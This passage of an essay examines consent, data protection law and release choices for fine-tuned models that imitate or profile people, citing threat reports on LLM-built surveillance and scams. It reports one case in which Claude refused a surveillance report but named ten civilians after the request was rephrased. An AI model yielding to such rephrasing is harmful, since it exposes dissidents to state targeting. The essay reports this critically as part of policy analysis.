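Fine-tuning makes the clearest difference when a model imitates someone. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025) describes experiments in which a Llama model with 8 billion weights was fine-tuned on one person's emails to write like them. About 75 emails gave most of the improvement that hundreds did. Human judges told to be suspicious still rated more than half of the resulting emails genuine. The training took a few hours on a graphics card costing about $1,200.

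The alternative, showing a general model some samples and asking it to copy the style, gave clearly worse imitations, even with a stronger model. The measurements covered only a handful of people, and "more than half" is hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges accepted real emails. Ordinary emails are also short, which gives an imitator fewer chances to make a mistake.

Longer texts show the same difference. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), models and trained writers imitated well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words, and readers chose the closer match without knowing which was which. When the models had only instructions and examples, the odds that expert readers would choose the model's passage were about a sixth of the odds that they would choose the human's (an odds ratio of 0.16). After the models were fine-tuned on each author's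 complete works, the ratio was 8.16 in the model's favour. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar reversal when experts chose the text they preferred.

Most people have not published novels, and *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) reports that general models without fine-tuning still struggle to imitate the implicit writing styles of everyday authors. The email results suggest that fine-tuning narrows this gap with a fairly small sample of 75 emails, and many people have sent that many to one colleague.

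Copying how a person would think or react is much harder than copying their style. Cho and Cheong (*Personality Latents*, 2026) trained a small add-on that steers an unchanged model towards an individual, using only that person's posts. They then interviewed the model and checked whether its answers revealed that person's personality. They tested the method on 120 people from each of three collections and scored two of the collections by AUC. AUC is the chance that the method ranks a random person with a trait above a random person without it, and guessing gives 0.5.

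On the first collection, where people had declared their own personality type on a forum, the AUC was 0.782, though this may partly reflect how people there write about personality types. On essays by people who had taken a personality questionnaire, it was 0.588. On the third collection, the correlation between the model's apparent personality and the person's test results was only 0.164. The method therefore does not yet imitate an ordinary person convincingly.

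Giving a model more facts about a person does not necessarily make its predictions about them more accurate. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of people and asked them to predict behaviour in marketing tasks. Descriptions with only age and gender gave 61.8% accuracy, while detailed customer profiles gave 52.7% when a model wrote them and 50.7% when experts did. This evidence suggests that a simulation that reliably predicts how a particular person will vote or what they will buy is not a realistic threat today, although a fake email in their style is.

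Publishers should also worry about impersonation when they release an adapter trained on one person's emails, because it can be used to impersonate that person, whatever its maker intended. This is less of a concern for a model fine-tuned to classify thousands of people's posts, which is of little use for imitating any of them.

### Observed uses

AI companies publish reports on customers they have banned, and these are the best evidence that people use language models for targeting outside laboratories.

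The case closest to the invented example dates from February 2025. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a tool that monitored social media. According to the pitches, the tool looked for conversations about Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights protests, and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. The code most often named llama3.1:8b as the model that did the analysis. This is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the same base model the invented group uses.

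OpenAI could not verify the pitches or see whether anyone had deployed the tool. The case is therefore good evidence that somebody tried to build a surveillance tool on an open-weight model, but only weak evidence that the tool worked. The model name in the code is the standard model's, so nothing in the account suggests that the developers had fine-tuned it.

Later reports describe similar plans. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), one user wanted promotional material for a "probe" that would scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted help with a proposal for a tool to select individuals. It would compare transport bookings with police records and give warning when people classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk travelled. OpenAI again could not confirm that anyone had used either tool. A user asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia and got only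 public information, which did not identify the organisers.

Some operations have been carried out. CyberScoop's article on a February 2026 OpenAI report describes a campaign against Chinese dissidents at home and abroad that used hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models. Its members forged documents and sometimes impersonated US officials to intimidate people. OpenAI learned all this from a single account, whose user had uploaded internal reports. Those reports may be exaggerated, as internal reports often are, but the user had no obvious reason to invent them for a chatbot.

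Criminals also select people to target. ASIS, an association of security professionals, relays a case from Anthropic's threat reports in which someone on a Russian-speaking forum used Claude to turn stolen browsing data into profiles of potential victims. Ordinary fraud can be tailored more crudely. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam that often targeted American men in their 40s who worked in medicine, and approached them by replying to their posts about golf.

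The most recent evidence is Anthropic's September report (2026), which describes surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) says the users had links to the governments of Mali, China and Iran, and that in Mali a single consultant built such a system for the security authorities. Work on that scale would once have required a team of engineers.

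*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a digest of the report by the anoni.net community, dates the operations to between January and July 2026. The digest's Chinese edition adds that in one case Claude refused to write a surveillance report, but produced guidance that named ten civilians after the user rephrased the request. The digest also covers a commentary in which researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that studies digital surveillance, point out that the report does not prove that any of this led to a physical attack.

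Governments also buy such tools openly. Zhukova (2025) reported in *ICE Turns to AI for Social Media Surveillance* that US immigration authorities signed a $5.7 million contract for AI software that monitors social media.

Threat reports miss a great deal, because a company sees only its own customers. People who run an open-weight model privately appear in these reports only if they also ask a commercial chatbot for help, as the developers of the Llama-based tool did. One of the surveillance systems in Anthropic's report ran entirely on local models. Anthropic banned the account of the person who had used Claude to build it, but could not switch the system off.

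## What consent would have to cover

People targeted by surveillance tools and scams have usually agreed only to post something online. That agreement covers much less than people who build or use models often assume.

### Four consents

Consent is a person's free and informed agreement to something specific. With a fine-tuned model, a person could agree to four different things.

| Consent to | What the person accepts | Example with the invented depression model |
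|---|---|---|
| Publication | Other people may read the post | An author writes on a public forum about sleeping badly |
| Training | Somebody may use the post to train a model | The post becomes a training example |
| Analysis | Somebody may run the finished model on the person's writing | An employer runs the model on the author's account |
| Action | Somebody may treat the person differently because of the result | The employer rejects the author |

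Consent to one use of a person's posts does not imply consent to another. A volunteer who gives old posts to researchers may not want anyone to screen their account. Someone may let a doctor analyse their posts without agreeing to let the doctor call their family about the result.

People easily confuse training with analysis because both involve the model, but the two usually affect different people. Suppose the invented group's training posts came from 10,000 authors on a platform with 100 million users, and an employer screens 1,000 job applicants who use that platform. The expected number of applicants in the training set is

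1,000 × 10,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.1

In about nine cases in ten, there would be no consent. Even if all 10,000 authors had signed a consent form, the applicants would not have agreed to anything.

Ethics approval has the same gap. University ethics committees mainly consider risks to the people whose data the researchers use. US federal rules instruct committees not to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) criticise ethics committees and funders for often overlooking the risk that someone will reuse a medical model for another purpose. The invented group's approval would protect the 10,000 authors but not the applicants.

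### Samaritans Radar

In October 2014 Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched a free web app called Samaritans Radar. Once a Twitter user signed up, the app monitored the tweets of everyone that user followed, looking for particular words and phrases. When it found a worrying tweet, it emailed the subscriber a link and advice on how to respond. The charity wanted to give people a second chance to notice a friend's distress.

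Samaritans Radar matched keywords, so it raised no issue of consent to training. Critics objected to how it analysed tweets and how the results were acted on. Samaritans now acknowledges that it never notified the people it monitored or asked for their consent. Critics feared that people would censor their tweets, making Twitter less useful to those who sought support there. They also noted that a bully could subscribe to learn when a victim was struggling.

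ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash* describes the charity's main concession, letting people opt out by sending it a direct message. This helped only those who had heard of the app. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, argued that the app's guesses were themselves new personal data. Their accuracy was far from certain, and the people concerned had not agreed to anyone producing them or passing them on.

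Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, less than two weeks after the launch, and apologised a week later. It closed the app permanently the following March. In Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently*, the charity's chief executive attributes the closure to concerns about data protection and privacy, and says Samaritans deleted the associated data. Samaritans could close the app and delete the data because it ran the app itself, unlike a group that has published its model's weights.

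### The argument that public posts need no consent

People who defend tools like Radar often argue that the posts are public anyway. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Anyone can read the posts.
2. People who post publicly accept that others may use what they write.
3. A model only does faster what a human reader could do.
4. Nobody needs consent to read a post, so nobody needs it to run a model on one.

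The posts are not always public. In 2008 a team at Harvard released data from the Facebook profiles of an entire year of students. *But the data is already public* (Zimmer, 2010) describes how outsiders quickly identified the university despite the team's efforts to hide it. The project's leader replied that everything had already been available on Facebook. Zimmer objected that the team's student assistants came from the same university and may have been able to see profiles that were closed to outsiders. In *Ethics and social media*, the linguists D'Arcy and Young (2012) also distinguish Facebook from Twitter, because people on Facebook are not writing for the whole internet.

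Posts on an open forum are public in this sense, but the people who wrote them may not have accepted every use of them. In her theory of contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum holds that information carries the norms of the setting in which it was shared. She judges a flow of information by its sender, recipient and subject, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Someone who describes their insomnia on a support forum is writing for people with similar problems. If an employer collects the post to assess a job applicant, the recipient and the terms have both changed, although the post is still on the same page. Bernal (2014) similarly argued in *Samaritans Radar* that the app's creators had misunderstood what "public" means.

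Researchers who study public text have some good arguments against having to ask for consent. Getting permission from everyone who wrote half a million posts is rarely possible, and those who answered would probably differ from those who did not, which would bias, for example, an estimate of how common depression is. A linguist who counts pronouns in a million tweets exposes nobody. Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) defends an experiment in which Facebook altered what users saw to study their emotions. It argues that critics apply medical consent rules where they do not belong, and that people trade some privacy for a free service, as supermarket customers do with loyalty cards.

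These replies justify much of the research on groups, but they do not show that a model only does what a reader could do. A model can combine hundreds of posts that no human reader would have looked at together and produce information that the author never published, such as a diagnosis inferred from posts about sleeping badly. The Harvard project did something similar by hand. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Harvard's Privacy Meltdown* (2011), the team worked out students' race and ethnicity from their photographs and club memberships.

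The last step also leaves out the consequences for the person who wrote the post. Reading a post usually changes nothing for its author, but an author flagged by the model could lose their job. The argument therefore does not justify running the depression model on one person's account.

### Inference from other people's disclosures

Training only on posts from volunteers, as some people propose, would respect the volunteers but would not protect anyone else. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) explain why in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, using the example of Target, an American retailer that wanted to know which customers were pregnant. A few customers had signed up to its baby shower registry. Analysts looked for distinctive patterns in these women's purchases, then searched for the same patterns in other customers' records.

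Barocas and Nissenbaum use the term "tyranny of the minority" for cases where a few people's disclosures determine what a company can infer about everyone else. Withholding information protects a person less as the people who disclose it become more representative. Once a company has a representative sample, it can use easily observed data to guess what other people have withheld.

Applying a pattern to someone who did not ask for it needs more justification than learning the pattern from volunteers. Medicine has always used patterns learned from other people. Doctors estimate a smoker's risk of cancer from studies of other smokers, and nobody thinks those studies needed this smoker's permission. But the smoker went to the doctor for advice, while Target's customers had only bought groceries.

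Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent, but they think it has been relied on too heavily. In medicine, a patient sees a consent form only after experts have judged that the treatment or study is worth its risks. Online, a ticked box or the removal of names has often been enough to permit almost anything. They would first ask whether a practice is legitimate. An employer's depression screening would probably fail that test, so the employer would never get to ask applicants for consent.

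### Binding a model to its purpose

Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, propose a rule that would apply to the model itself. They imagine a hospital that trains a model to predict depression from voice recordings, using data from patients who volunteered to help improve psychiatric care. An insurer then obtains the model and runs it on people who phone for a quote. If the weights reveal nothing about the patients, data protection law does not restrict the transfer. As a real example of similar technology, heise online's *AI models* reports that one company offers employers software to recognise depressed applicants by their voices.

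European law already has a principle of purpose limitation for personal data. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) divides it into a duty to specify a purpose when collecting data and a duty to avoid later uses incompatible with that purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would extend the principle to trained models. People could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes its training data was collected for. Anyone training on an existing dataset, even an anonymised one, would have to prove what those purposes were. Developers of models with dangerous secondary uses would register with a public authority.

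Such a law would avoid the main weaknesses of a licence, but an authority would be no better than Meta at seeing what someone does in private with downloaded weights. The law should work best against insurers and other regulated companies, which have to answer questions about their methods.

The proposal would also be hard to apply to social media posts. People wrote them for friends or strangers, and the platform collected them to run a service and sell advertising, so a strict reading would forbid anyone to train the depression model. If the relevant purpose is instead the dataset compiler's, the invented group could choose one as broad as "mental health". The proposal is clearest where people gave their data for a stated reason, as the hospital's patients did.

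### Data protection law in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes close to separating the four consents, because each use of personal data needs its own justification. That justification can be consent, but Article 6 allows five other legal bases, including "legitimate interest". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together national regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains that the interest must be lawful and clearly stated, that there must be no less intrusive way to pursue it, and that the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

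For a model that infers health, several other articles matter more.

| GDPR article | Rule | Effect on the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| 4(4) | Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects, such as health | Running the model on an identifiable author's posts is profiling |
| 4(11) and 7 | Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people may withdraw it | Accepting a platform's terms is not consent to depression screening |
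| 9 | Nobody may process health data or other "special categories" without an exception, such as explicit consent | A flag needs an exception as well as a legal basis |
| 22 | People have a right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions made solely by automated means | An employer cannot simply let the model reject applicants |
| 35 | Organisations must assess the impact of high-risk processing in advance | A school or an employer would almost certainly have to do this |

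In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban in Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, so an incorrect flag can still fall under it.

Article 9(2)(e) exempts data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the court reads this exception narrowly. As the EDPB notes, the person must have intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. Announcing a diagnosis on an open account may meet this test, but posts that merely suggest depression do not make the depression itself manifestly public. The court also held that if someone collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. This could easily happen with a large collection of posts.

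The hypothetical group might still train its model without the authors' consent, because Article 9(2)(j) permits scientific research under national or EU law with suitable safeguards. An employer could not use that exception to screen applicants.

The EDPB's opinion also covers whether a model's weights count as personal data. It treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set, directly or through queries, is insignificant. The GDPR does not apply to the weights of an anonymous model, and unlawful training does not make later use of that model unlawful. If the model is not anonymous, a deployer should check whether the developer trained it lawfully. An author who refused consent to training may therefore have no claim against people who use an anonymous model. But anyone who runs the model on that author's posts is processing the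 author's data again and needs a justification for doing so.

### Possible changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to make it easier for companies to rely on legitimate interest when they develop or use AI. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the Council, which represents member governments, had dropped this clause from its draft in May. The Council restored the clause in the position it agreed on 21 October.

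noyb's *AI* (2026), by an Austrian privacy group, describes the Council's new Article 88bis as making almost any processing "in the context of AI" lawful without consent. This is an opponent's interpretation. White (2026), in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, describes the clause as a clarification of the legal basis that keeps "appropriate safeguards". She adds that the Council would keep the current definition of personal data and allow some use of sensitive data in training. Consent to training would lose much of its legal importance under either description. Analysis of a person's health is less affected, because a legitimate interest does not by itself lift the ban in Article 9.

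The change is not yet law. Parliament must agree on its own position before negotiations can start, and its political groups were still far apart in October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

### Bans on particular kinds of targeting

The EU's AI Act forbids some practices whether or not anyone consents. Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it does not cover the employer and the school in the invented example. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, a law firm's summary, lists inferring emotions from written text as an example outside the ban. An employer could break this rule by using a system to detect sadness in applicants'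 voices, but not by running the depression model on their posts.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. It could apply to a loan advert aimed at people the model had flagged, if their depression amounted to a disability. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a practice Article 5 does not ban may still break other laws. The employer's screening would almost certainly break the GDPR.

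Recruitment tools also fall into the AI Act's high-risk category, which requires testing and human oversight. An amendment that the European Parliament announced in *AI Act* (2026) postpones these requirements for recruitment tools to December 2027 and bans "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of people.

EU Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, governs political advertising. Under Article 18, anyone who uses personal data to target online political adverts must have collected the data from the person concerned and obtained their explicit consent for that purpose. They may not use profiling based on special categories of data, which include political opinions. A campaign therefore may not use a fine-tuned model to infer voters' politics from their posts and choose adverts accordingly, even with their consent. The regulation treats this use as illegitimate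 in itself, much as Barocas and Nissenbaum recommend.

### The United States

No general US federal law requires consent to training or analysis. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it does not stop a stranger from inferring depression from someone's posts. Federal research rules exempt much work on publicly available information from full ethics review.

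American law more often restricts what people do with a result. The Americans with Disabilities Act limits what employers may ask about health before they offer someone a job, and rejecting an applicant over perceived depression may be unlawful discrimination. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer who buys a background report to get the applicant's written permission. Like licence terms, these laws do little to stop an employer who secretly ignores them.

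Some states go further, such as California, whose privacy act counts inferences about a person as personal information. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier list it among the laws with a purpose limit. But the act excludes much of what people post publicly, and it mostly lets them opt out instead of requiring companies to ask first.

### Hard cases

A clinician who runs the model with a patient's permission comes closest to having full consent, because the patient can agree both to the analysis and to discussing the result. For that consent to be informed and free, the patient must know how often the model's flags are wrong and be able to refuse without affecting their care. The consent does not allow the clinician to tell an insurer the result, or to screen relatives whose messages appear among the patient's posts.

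Parents can consent to medical treatment for a young child, so they could presumably agree to a screening too. But when a parent secretly scans a 15-year-old's posts, the person giving permission is also the person who wants the result. The GDPR may not apply, since Article 2(2)(c) excludes purely personal or household activities. The same exclusion might cover a former partner who runs the model at home, though harassment law could still apply. A sensible rule for parents is to ask the teenager, and to override a refusal only for a reason that would justify reading a diary, such as a specific sign of danger.

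An employer could have every applicant's signature and still lack valid consent. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier note that applicants for jobs, housing and insurance often have to agree or lose their chance, and the GDPR does not treat consent as free when the person has no real choice. Consent could be valid if an employee asked an independent health service for a screening and the service never told the employer who had used it.

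Whether a researcher needs a public figure's consent depends largely on the trait being inferred. Politicians make speeches for the public to judge, so a researcher needs no permission to classify the policies in them. Voters may also have an interest in a candidate's health, but that does not make a guess about it reliable. In 1964 a magazine polled American psychiatrists on whether Barry Goldwater, a presidential candidate, was psychologically fit for office. Their professional association later adopted the "Goldwater rule", under which psychiatrists should not give a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and been authorised to give it. A depression model that scores a politician's speeches has an even weaker basis for a diagnosis, because someone else often wrote them.

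## Deciding what to release and to whom

Before publishing a depression model, the group that built it cannot ask for consent from the people the model might later screen, because nobody knows yet who they will be. The group can still decide which parts of the model to publish and who may have them.

### From public weights to no release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranks release options on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API (which lets other programs send the model requests), downloadable weights, and fully open release with training data and all other components. Gating is a separate choice, because a developer can limit who uses a hosted model or who downloads one. Solaiman based the scale on general models announced between 2018 and 2022. Groups that fine-tune a model can also publish only an adapter or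 only their code.

| Option | What it prevents | Cost to reproducibility | Can the group undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Very little | Lowest | No, because copies remain |
| Gated weights | Casual and anonymous downloads | Low, if approval is quick and fair | Only for future applicants |
| Adapter only | Almost nothing if the base model is public | Low, while the base model stays available | No |
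| Hosted access | Altering the model; unlimited private use | Moderate: outsiders can test answers but not study the weights | Yes |
| Code without weights | Immediate use by people without suitable data | High, unless others can get the same data | No, but the weights stay private |
| No release | Direct use of the model | Highest | Yes, the group can publish later |

Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloads, because approved users can simply pass the weights on, but she still considers it a useful barrier. Its reliability falls as the number of users grows. If each of 200 approved users independently had a 1% chance of sharing the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be

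1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Hosting gives the group much more control. A limit on requests would stop an employer from screening 1,000 applicants with the hypothetical model, but it wouldn't stop a former partner from pasting in one person's posts. The service's logs would also contain sensitive text about people who never used it.

The provider of a hosted model can withdraw it at any time. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to two of its Claude models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Researchers who depended on those models could no longer continue or repeat their experiments.

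Withholding the weights while publishing the code protects less than it seems to if the training data is public, because anyone can use that data to retrain the model. At the price given earlier, retraining on the invented group's 150 million tokens would cost about $66.

A group can move from a closed release to an open one but not back, which is a good reason to start cautiously. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied possible harms in the meantime. A staged release needs good security, though. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

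### The case for openness

Solaiman's main argument for access is that without it, a few rich companies decide how AI develops and whose values it reflects. The people most affected by these systems rarely work at such companies, and a model that few people have examined is more likely to work badly for some groups. A university's depression classifier does little to concentrate power, but the argument for outside examination still applies. A critic who has the weights can test the model on any dialect without asking its developers, who could refuse an unwelcome test if they offered only hosted access. Public weights also let a clinic run the model on its own computers, without sending patients' messages to an outside server.

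*OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows how secrecy can hinder research. The researchers wanted to compare models that predict health from phone and watch data. Apple and Google had described leading models of this kind without publishing the weights or training code, so the researchers had to build their own versions. The new models performed strongly, but carefully tuned older methods remained highly competitive. Outsiders could hardly have made that comparison while both the models and the data stayed private.

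### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. People who favour releasing a model often argue as follows:

1. A publisher should count only the harm that would not happen without the release.
2. People who want to misuse the model can already do the same thing with other tools.
3. The release does not make misuse much cheaper, easier or more accurate.
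4. The release therefore adds little harm, so its benefits should decide the matter.

The second premise is true of the invented model, because general models can already flag signs of depression. It is therefore fair to compare the invented model with the base model, which anyone can download and run at about the same cost.

The third premise is less certain. Suppose the base model, given only instructions, catches 70% of depressed people and wrongly flags 20% of the others. These figures are invented too. For 1,000 job applicants, the two models would compare like this:

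| | Base model with instructions | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed applicants flagged | 35 | 40 |
| Other applicants flagged | 190 | 95 |
| Total flagged | 225 | 135 |

An employer who switched to the fine-tuned model would reject 90 fewer people. But employers who would never have trusted a general chatbot might use this model because of its accuracy, its published test results and a university's name. If the release increased the number of applicants screened by more than two-thirds, employers would reject more people in total. Even without an increase, they would reject more applicants with depression.

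The first premise causes trouble when many groups rely on it. Each group compares its model with those others have already released, so twenty small improvements can add up to a much better screening tool even though no single release added much.

Withholding a model can also do harm if it slows down people who would use it for protection. This matters a lot in computer security, where the same tool can help attackers break into software and help maintainers repair it. It matters less for the depression model, because a copy would do little to protect a job applicant. Auditors would lose more if the model were withheld, though they could do much of their work through hosted access.

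On balance, releasing the invented model's weights adds a modest risk. Releasing the labelled training posts adds a larger one, because someone could trace the people who wrote them, and no general model supplies such a collection. Releasing an adapter trained to imitate one person's emails would be riskier still, because fine-tuning improves imitation more than other abilities.

### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned an open model with 6 billion weights on three and a half years of posts from a notoriously toxic board on the website 4chan. Bots running the resulting model, GPT-4chan, wrote more than 30,000 posts on the site within 48 hours, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI. Kilcher then uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, despite saying in a video that the model was not ready to deploy.

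After researchers objected, Hugging Face removed the feature that let visitors try the model on its page, then blocked downloads. People had already downloaded it more than a thousand times. Hugging Face looked for a way to reopen access for researchers, but said it "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would ensure people used the model only for research.

No restriction on downloads could meet that standard. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who compared the case with medical research, proposed a more realistic one: a registration form, a description of the planned research and a signed agreement. This would have deterred people who only wanted a quick joke, though a determined troll could still have repeated the fine-tuning.

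The block also hindered research. Kilcher had reported that GPT-4chan scored higher than both its base model and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give truthful answers. According to the newsletter, this result probably reveals more about the test than about the model. Other researchers could have checked this more easily with the weights.

### Partial releases

Other researchers have released some components and restricted or withheld the rest. Schuetz and colleagues published the code and model weights for *OpenMHC* openly, but researchers must accept a data use agreement before downloading the health data. Participants had chosen whether to share their data with Stanford University alone or with qualified researchers worldwide, and the release includes only the 11,894 of 16,993 who chose the wider option. The invented group cannot copy this approach for its training posts unless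 it asks the people who wrote them.

*LibriBrain* (Özdogan, Landau and colleagues, 2025) places a lighter restriction on more than 50 hours of brain recordings from one volunteer listening to audiobooks. Anyone can download the recordings under a non-commercial licence, which the researchers use as an ethical safeguard. The licence may deter companies from building products on the data, but it does little for the volunteer's privacy. The immediate danger seems small, since the baseline model identified individual speech sounds with a balanced accuracy of only 4.0%, against 2.6% for guessing. But the recordings will still be in circulation if methods improve, and by then the volunteer might no longer agree to share them.

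Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) withheld the models they trained for *Laissez-Faire Harms*, a study of bias in 500,000 texts written by five language models. To find the names and gender references in those texts, they fine-tuned a version of ChatGPT on 150 hand-labelled examples, and its precision was about 98%. Withholding such a tool probably hinders other researchers little, because they could label 150 examples themselves. For the same reason, withholding it gives little protection against misuse.

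### Removing training data

A developer can also try to make a model less dangerous before releasing it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the rest, since finding a flaw in a program requires understanding how it works. Moonshot could not remove that skill without ruining a model it sells partly for programming. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model on hacking material again.

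Moonshot's openness about the change is still useful. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls it unusual for a company to explain at launch how it measured and reduced a dangerous ability. He also notes that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until it published the weights.

Removing training data cannot make the depression model safe, because the risky ability is the one the group wants. It can still protect the people who wrote the training posts. The model normally answers yes or no, but someone with the weights could make it generate text, which might include fragments of those posts. The group should therefore remove names, usernames and unusual personal details before training.

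### What conferences ask of authors

Researchers who present a model at a major conference must answer a checklist of questions about its release. The two most relevant checklists come from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a society for researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language.

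| Subject | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Describe the safeguards for any data or model with a high risk of misuse | Discuss potential risks, such as surveillance, and consider remedies such as gated release |
| Licences | Credit the owners of existing data, code and models, and respect their terms | Discuss the terms of everything used or released |
| Intended use | Document the limits of anything new | Say whether each component was used as its makers intended, and state the intended use of anything new |

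Some of ACL's guidance closely fits the invented group. It warns that some text sources forbid users from inferring health or other protected traits. It also says that models derived from research data should be used only for research, which would rule out an employer's screening tool. Authors must discuss their work's effects on society even if an ethics committee has approved it. NeurIPS asks authors to consider harm from a system that works as intended, as well as from errors and misuse.

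Neither conference requires authors to publish weights. NeurIPS lets authors provide access to a hosted model as one way for others to reproduce their results. Its Code of Ethics calls for controlled access to high-risk models, but also for enough access to weights and code to allow outside scrutiny, and authors have to decide how to balance the two.

Both conferences let authors answer "no" to items on these checklists if they justify it properly, so authors can admit to having no safeguards and still publish. NeurIPS rejects papers that omit the checklist, and ACL rejects papers that systematically fail to support their answers.

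### How authors answer

ACL began publishing completed Responsible NLP checklists with EMNLP 2025, one of its main conferences. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 3,214 of them. In the main track, 53% of authors did not report discussing potential risks. When authors answered "no" to a question and were required to explain, 44.9% gave no explanation or wrote ten words or fewer.

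These figures overstate the neglect somewhat. ACL expects many papers to be basic research without a particular application, and a short explanation can be good enough. But some of the "yes" answers are doubtful too. Jinnath and Zhao found authors who cited their limitations section as a discussion of risks, though it covered only technical problems.

Ethics statements have a similar weakness. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) extracted 1,580 statements from 8,048 ACL papers from 2022 and 2023. Most contained disclaimers, for example that the researchers had followed ACL's code or paid their annotators fairly. More than a third identified no ethical issue. Even in research on attacking language systems, most of the papers reviewed by *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) did not mention misuse.

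*Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020) raised the stricter possibility of a structured risk assessment for every release of code or a model, with a management plan wherever authors found a risk. For a fine-tuned model, this would be more useful than another general statement because the model's authors would have to say who will approve requests and handle complaints after publication.

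### Who is responsible for misuse

Researchers disagree about how much responsibility they have for misuse. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a 2022 survey of 480 respondents, asked whether it is unethical to build systems that people can easily misuse. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports that 59% agreed. Solaiman says about half of researchers hold professionals responsible for the misuse of a system they released. The 2022 survey reports that its sample contained too many Americans and probably too many academics and senior researchers.

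Kaffee and colleagues ran a smaller survey, with only 48 complete responses, on what researchers do about misuse. Of their respondents, 77% considered misuse somewhat or very important to their own research, but only 46% thought about it often or always, and 31.8% took no steps to prevent it. The most common precaution was to choose a task that seemed hard to misuse. Respondents mostly considered misuse when planning a project or writing it up, and less often after publication, when other people could get the model. People who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey, so the true share who do nothing may be higher.

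A publisher who could foresee that someone would use a model to cause harm, and could easily make that harm less likely, bears some responsibility for it. One reader of the newsletter's article on GPT-4chan disagreed, arguing that sharing a model wrongs nobody and that only the person who uses it to cause harm is responsible. That person does deserve most of the blame, but several people can share responsibility for one harm.

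By that standard, the invented group should keep the training posts private and publish its code and a detailed model card. It could host the model for six months with a limit on requests and invite outsiders to test it. If the tests went well, it could then give the weights to researchers and clinics who sign an agreement not to run the model on identifiable people without their consent. The group should keep the weights private unless someone will review applications for them for years, probably long after the grant has ended.

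## How fine-tuning makes a model fail in new ways

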